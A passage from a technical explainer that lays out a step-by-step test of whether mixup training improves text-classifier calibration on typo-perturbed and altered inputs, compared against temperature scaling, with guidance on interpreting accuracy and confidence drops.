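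If a perturbation changes a text's correct label and nobody notices, the model looks overconfident, as it does with other wrong labels in held-out data. The test does not work at all for some tasks, such as CoLA, where a typo can itself make an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

### A short test

The following test needs one ordinary model and one mixup model, each with its own temperature fitted on clean held-out text:

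1. Take at least 1,000 labelled test texts and make copies with typos in 5%, 10% and 20% of the words of three or more letters. Use swapped, missing, extra and neighbouring-key letters, and protect "not", "no", "never" and "without".
2. Make another copy in lower case without punctuation, and one with filtered synonyms.
3. Save the copies and use the same ones for every model. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) does this with typos at five levels of severity.
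4. Have someone label 100 texts from each kind of alteration without seeing the original labels, and look into every disagreement. If no label has changed, the true rate is probably below 3%.
5. Run both models on every copy, with and without their temperatures.
6. For each alteration, report accuracy, average confidence, the signed gap and ECE for all four versions, along with how far accuracy and confidence fell from the clean text.

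The drops in accuracy and confidence are the most informative numbers. Suppose 10% typos cut both models' accuracy by 8 points. If confidence after temperature scaling falls by 3 points in the ordinary model and 7 in the mixup model, mixup has made confidence track the loss of accuracy more closely. If it falls by 3 points in both, mixup has added nothing beyond temperature scaling. If it falls by 15 points in the mixup model, that model has become underconfident on text with typos.

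Another useful comparison is an ordinary model whose temperature is fitted on a mixture of clean and misspelled held-out texts. This requires no new training or labels, so mixup should have to beat it before anyone adopts mixup to handle misspelled text. The typos used to fit the temperature should come from different texts than the test copies, and preferably from a different typo generator, because real users' mistakes won't match either generator exactly.
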